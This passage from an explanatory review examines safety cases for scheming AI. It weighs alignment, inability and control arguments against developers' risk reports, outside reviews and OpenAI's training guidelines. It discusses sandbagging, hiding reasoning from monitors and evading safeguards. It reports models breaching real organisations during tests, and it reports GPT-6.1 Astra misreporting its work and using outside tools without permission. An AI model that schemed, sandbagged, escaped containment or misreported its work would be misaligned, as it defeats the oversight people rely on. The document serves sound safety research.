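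A model's inconsistency is also a weak basis for an inability argument. A model that succeeds at a harmful task one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It is safe only if someone notices the failures and stops it, which again depends on safeguards.

Two of the reviewers and four other researchers later adapted Google DeepMind's case for a customer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could use to build its own control argument, but that AI developers don't currently provide one. The company knows its own safeguards but doesn't know the model's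 weaknesses. Even a developer that knows the model doesn't know how every customer will use it.

### What a control argument assumes

In a control argument, the developer allows that the model may be scheming and tries to show that the safeguards would hold. The argument can therefore work even for a model that could do great harm without those safeguards. The evidence comes from testers who act as the schemer and try to get past the safeguards. If they try hard and rarely succeed, the developer has some reason to think that a real schemer would rarely succeed either.

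Balesni and colleagues treat a control argument as an inability argument that takes the safeguards into account. It therefore needs most of the same premises, including complete threat models, realistic tasks and the absence of sandbagging. If the testers use the model to carry out attacks and it holds back, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. But the testers can design the attacks themselves, so the test doesn't depend entirely on the model's effort.

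The testers have to be at least as good at beating the safeguards as the model is. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show this, though they list some advantages that testers currently have. Testers can learn from failed attacks, while a schemer would probably be caught after one. They may also know the company's security procedures and have tools that the model lacks. But a model that works inside the company might learn about those procedures from the code and messages it reads.

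Small doubts about the testers' skill can account for most of the estimated success rate. In the data-preparing example, 0.75% of attacks succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is better at attacking than the testers, in which case 20% of its attacks would succeed. The overall success rate is then 0.8 × 0.75% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.6%. To keep it below 1%, the developer would have to be almost 99% confident that the testers are as good as the agent.

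The testers also need a reason to try their hardest. Finding a serious flaw can delay a release, which is awkward for people who own shares in the company or answer to managers who want to launch. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying testers more for finding bigger flaws and bringing in outsiders whose income doesn't depend on the release.

Good safeguards can get worse over time. People who review an AI system's work may stop paying attention after months without an incident. If they miss 1% of attacks at first and 10% a year later, and there is no other protection, each attack becomes ten times as likely to succeed even though the model hasn't changed. Regular drills with simulated attacks can help keep reviewers alert and would reveal some of the decline.

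The safeguards must also apply wherever the model runs. Someone who steals its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the safeguards. Theft is less of a problem for an argument that the model couldn't do serious harm anywhere, at least until the thief makes the model more capable. An alignment argument also needs secure weights, because a thief could retrain the model to have different goals.

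Control arguments also assume that the model stays inside the environment its developer set up. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Whether or not any of these models was scheming, developers need evidence that containment works before they test a capable model.

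In April, the reviewers had described a similar scenario, in which a researcher accidentally gives a test environment too much access. They judged that a model could do severe harm this way without stealth or situational awareness, so the risk would remain even if Google DeepMind's tests correctly showed that the model lacked both.

### How the three arguments compare

Control arguments are probably the easiest to support for a model that is capable of serious harm, because testers can attack the safeguards directly. For a much weaker model, an inability argument may be enough and is simpler to make.

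| | Alignment | Inability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The model won't scheme even if it could | The model can't scheme, or can't cause severe harm by scheming | Safeguards would prevent severe harm even if the model schemed |
| **Main evidence** | Good behaviour in tests, clean results from probes and monitors, experiments on training | Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Testers' failure to get past the safeguards |
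| **Weakest premise** | A schemer would have given itself away | The model did its best on the tests | The testers are at least as good at beating the safeguards as the model |
| **As models improve** | Tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them, but the argument doesn't require the model's abilities to stay limited | Fails once the model gains the dangerous abilities, and becomes doubtful once it can sandbag unnoticed | Can outlast inability, but fails once the model can beat safeguards that the testers can't |

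## How do developers' published risk reports combine these arguments?

A developer can combine alignment, inability and control arguments. Anthropic uses all three in its reports on the risk from its models, and OpenAI has begun to ask for a similar combination before it continues training its most capable models.

### When inability runs out

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for models whose dangerous abilities a developer can no longer rule out. It thought the cleanest argument for models at the time was that they couldn't cause a catastrophe, and it wanted to know what could replace that argument.

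The imaginary developer in the sketches has to assume that its model could sabotage the company's work across many separate tasks, hide its behaviour or abilities until people are using it, and undermine any oversight it takes part in, such as grading another model's tests. Anthropic called the problem recursive because a model with these abilities could also sabotage the tests meant to show it is safe.

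One sketch relies on the model's internals. Researchers break the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to accompany a concept such as deception. Software ends any session in which one of the most worrying features becomes active. The developer also puts the model in tempting situations while steering it to believe that nobody is monitoring it. Researchers test the features on three model organisms, and in the sketch the features are active every time an organism misbehaves.

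Anthropic's evidence here is hypothetical and deliberately optimistic, but it still isn't very strong. If a method catches three out of three unrelated model organisms, it could still miss up to 63% of such organisms, at the 95% confidence level. At that miss rate, a clean result might be only 1.6 times as likely from a harmless model as from a flawed one. Anthropic thought none of the sketches fully succeeded, and it gave no probabilities.

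The sketches also include a rule that developers should avoid training a model against any measurement they will later need as evidence, because the model may learn to evade it.

### From dozens of small claims to eight

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, applied this kind of reasoning to real models. They concluded that the risk of the models' misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic (2025) presented the report as practice, because Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold at which the company expected to need such an argument under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs based on its abilities.

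In a talk published as *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a team member said the team had made a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. For each of nine pathways to harm, they then wrote a couple of pages explaining how the evidence showed that the risk was low. With this structure, a false claim undermines only the arguments that use it, but a reader has to work out which claims several arguments share.

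By February 2026, Anthropic's argument about sabotage followed an order that suits Bayes' rule. The *Risk Report* (2026) for that month starts with prior expectations, based on earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it is to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for research, and then gives the results of the alignment assessment.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. It classifies misalignment by whether Anthropic knows about it and by whether it is pervasive or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in certain situations. A typical schemer would have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment, but if a model started scheming only after reading something during its work, its misalignment might count as context-dependent.

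The conclusion is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The last column of the table is inferred from how the claims fit together.

| Claim | Kind of argument | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability | Monitors may miss more, which weakens claims 5 and 6 |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Mainly alignment | Claim 5 has to bear more of the weight |
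| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Alignment | Only claims 1 and 6 stand between the model and a catastrophe |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mainly alignment | Claim 5 has to bear more of the weight |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Control | Safety depends on claims 2 and 4 |
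| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Control | Safety depends on claims 1 and 3 |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Completeness | The company may have overlooked a serious danger even if it is right about all the others |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Security | Somebody could make a model dangerous on purpose |

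Most of these claims have a backup, so the conclusion could still be true if one of them were false. Claim 7 has none, because evidence about known dangers doesn't show that the list of dangers is complete.

The claims give likelihoods in words that could describe very different levels of risk. Suppose "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in claim 6 means 60%. The risk from unknown pervasive misalignment is then at most 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the same words mean 1% and 75%, it is at most 0.25%. The actual risk could be lower, because a misaligned model might never try to cause a catastrophe or might lack the ability. To bring the risk below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention, these two possibilities would have to reduce it by a factor of more than 20 in the first case and more than 2.5 in the second.

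### How the alignment claim is built

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four smaller claims, and makes none of them as strongly as claim 3 itself:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced unknown pervasive misalignment.
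- Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

Several moderate pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion. Suppose the first three points together justify a prior of 15%, and "very unlikely" means 5%. The alignment assessment then has to provide a likelihood ratio of only about 3.4. Redwood Research guesses that behavioural testing could provide a ratio of 2, which would lower 15% to 8%, and Anthropic also has evidence from other methods. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the required ratio is about 17, and it is much harder to believe that the assessment provides that.

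The first and last points could easily fail together. Earlier models seemed safe partly because they did well in earlier alignment assessments, so if models can fool this year's assessment, their predecessors may have fooled last year's. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

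The second point doesn't depend on the new model's good behaviour. If people who try to produce misaligned models usually fail, producing one by accident seems less likely. But Mitrani Hadida and colleagues succeeded with one family of models and failed with another, so "somewhat unlikely" is about the strongest conclusion this kind of evidence can support.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude's approval would add almost nothing to the case that it isn't scheming, since a schemer would approve too. Its criticisms could still be useful, because people can check whether they are right.

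### What do "very low" and "low" commit Anthropic to?

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic explained "very low but not negligible" by saying that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a catastrophe, as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both phrases are vague, so two readers could agree that a risk is "very low" while one means 1% and the other means one in a million.

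Readers can see from a rating like this whether Anthropic thinks the risk has gone up or down, but they can't use it to work out whether the risk is acceptable, how strong the evidence has to be, or how much a new safeguard has helped.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm between the releases of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts the risk at "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

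More uncertainty can raise a risk estimate even if the most likely scenario hasn't changed. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its safety argument is right, and estimates the risk at 0.1% if the argument is right and 2% if it is wrong. The overall risk is about 0.2%. If an incident reduces that confidence to 85%, the overall risk rises to about 0.4%, although the developer still thinks 0.1% is probably the right figure.

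Good test results haven't reversed the change. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model scored better than any previous model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was also much less likely than recent models to step outside the boundaries it had been given. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still rates the risk as "low", as the August report did.

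Leaving the rating at "low" after the audit is the right response if the developer thinks a capable schemer would also do well in the audit. But the scale has so few steps that "low" might still have been the right rating even if the audit had halved the risk.

### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

METR reviewed the 2025 pilot and agreed with its conclusion. METR had seen redacted and unredacted drafts, as well as other material from Anthropic.

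METR also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, publishing one review of the 11 February version and another of a revised version it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). In the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

METR had sharper objections to a different part of the February risk report, on AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the use of staff surveys, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Neither objection is about scheming, but an argument about scheming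 could make both kinds of mistake. Staff may misjudge how well they would notice sabotage, and a model might do serious damage before it reaches the ability level that a developer is watching for.

The February report also went out of date quickly. Its claims covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they didn't apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

METR had much less information to review for the August report than for the pilot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but they can't check whether the company ran a test properly or left out an unfavorable result.

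Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process. If the reviewers wrote what they thought, the veto doesn't make a favourable published review less convincing. But when a company has this right and no review appears, outsiders can't tell whether nobody wrote one or the company blocked it.

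In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't. He would have requested one, and he also found it odd that the report's core threats didn't include cyber risks.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Anthropic's reports mostly cover models that already exist. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

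The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff should run the training, and how they should investigate incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of technical safeguards:

- **Alignment:** Developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, check the training data with AI agents and by hand, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking them.
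- **Containment:** Developers attack their own isolated environments and research systems, using versions of the model from the training run itself, and fix the weaknesses they find.
- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. Developers store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

Each group partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. If training produces a misaligned model, containment limits what it can reach, and monitoring should catch it if it tries to get out. The records help investigators find the cause so that developers can correct the training. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because the model might then learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic's 2024 sketches include the same precaution.

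OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that sandboxing and monitoring matter most during training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model is aligned. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once the model has broader access. OpenAI now thinks that frontier training should take place without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, though sandbagging could undermine those tests too.

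Response time is another limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore continue the activity for about an hour after a concern surfaces, unless an automatic pause stops it sooner.

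According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also require staff to write down why a run might go wrong, and senior leaders to approve it. He called the full version a good aspirational list, but didn't think that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted developers to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a good suggestion, because a company that counts only successful attempts could conclude that a system is aligned when the safeguards are just stopping it. Any attempt is evidence about alignment, and a successful one is also evidence about the safeguards.

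### The claim that the others depend on

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
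- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first claim helps to set the prior, and the next two are about the absence of bad behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends largely on the fourth claim. Suppose that tests and monitoring of internal use would expose 80% of schemers if their reasoning is detectable and 10% if it isn't, and that they never flag non-schemers. If the fourth claim is true, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of non-scheming. If Apollo Research is only 60% confident in that claim, the ratio falls to 2.1.

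Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed shortly before they wrote to its oversight bodies are worried about this dependence. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme, and another, Mikita Balesni, was the lead author of the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the most capable models are becoming less monitorable. They argue that as long as developers rely on monitorability for safety, companies shouldn't go ahead with anything that reduces it further.

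Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove information just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

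### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

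The decision shows that a poor result on alignment tests can stop a release, but not that GPT-6.1 Astra was scheming. A model might misreport its work without any long-term plan, because training rewarded answers that looked complete, and a careful schemer would have tried to pass these tests.

Passing the same tests also doesn't show that a model isn't a schemer. Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 700 are well behaved, 200 are openly misaligned and 100 are schemers. If the tests block 5% of the well-behaved models, 70% of the openly misaligned ones and 10% of the schemers, then 815 models pass, and 90 of those are schemers.

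| | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Well behaved | 700 (70%) | 665 (82%) |
| Openly misaligned | 200 (20%) | 60 (7%) |
| Schemers | 100 (10%) | 90 (11%) |

The tests are worth running because they remove most of the openly misaligned models. But schemers make up a slightly larger share of the models that pass, because the tests block a larger fraction of the other models than of schemers. A developer can't use its success at catching open misbehaviour as evidence that it would catch a schemer.

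OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. If later versions pass the old tests, tests kept out of the new training would help show whether the models had become more honest or only better at passing those tests.

### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, three specialists in safety assurance and law at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written about using safety cases to decide whether to deploy a finished model.

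The specialists compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made good decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument that it is safe. The specialists think AI developers too often argue that a model is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided.

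They also object to how some researchers construct arguments. In one published example about cyberattacks, a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. For scheming, the missing step is the claim that a schemer would probably have failed the tests, which is often the weakest step in the argument.

The specialists instead begin with a risk assessment. Developers identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, decide what level is acceptable, and keep monitoring. The specialists illustrate this with a case study of two hazards, deceptive alignment and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

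Their criticism of relying on tests is especially strong for scheming, because a schemer can influence its test results but not the decisions its developers made before training it. But nobody understands how a training method affects a model's goals nearly as well as engineers understand how a blade's shape affects its strength. Evidence from development can therefore lower the prior, but probably not as far as it could for an engine.

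Anthropic's August report and OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer the criticism, because both deal with how training might produce misalignment. But OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and the specialists also dislike splitting a safety case into a separate part for each stage. OpenAI's November account, which runs from research to public release, is closer to what the specialists want.

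Austin Long, a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, is less sure that the traditional methods will work. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), he explains that engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then argue that the system is safe under specified conditions. They usually consider harm from the system's intended use, not from deliberate attacks. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems.

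Scheming is a good example of his concern. Engineers normally expect any adversary to be outside the system they are assessing, but a schemer is part of it. It may also behave differently once it recognises that the specified conditions no longer apply. Starting the safety case earlier wouldn't solve either problem, but it would give developers more chances to collect evidence that the model can't influence.
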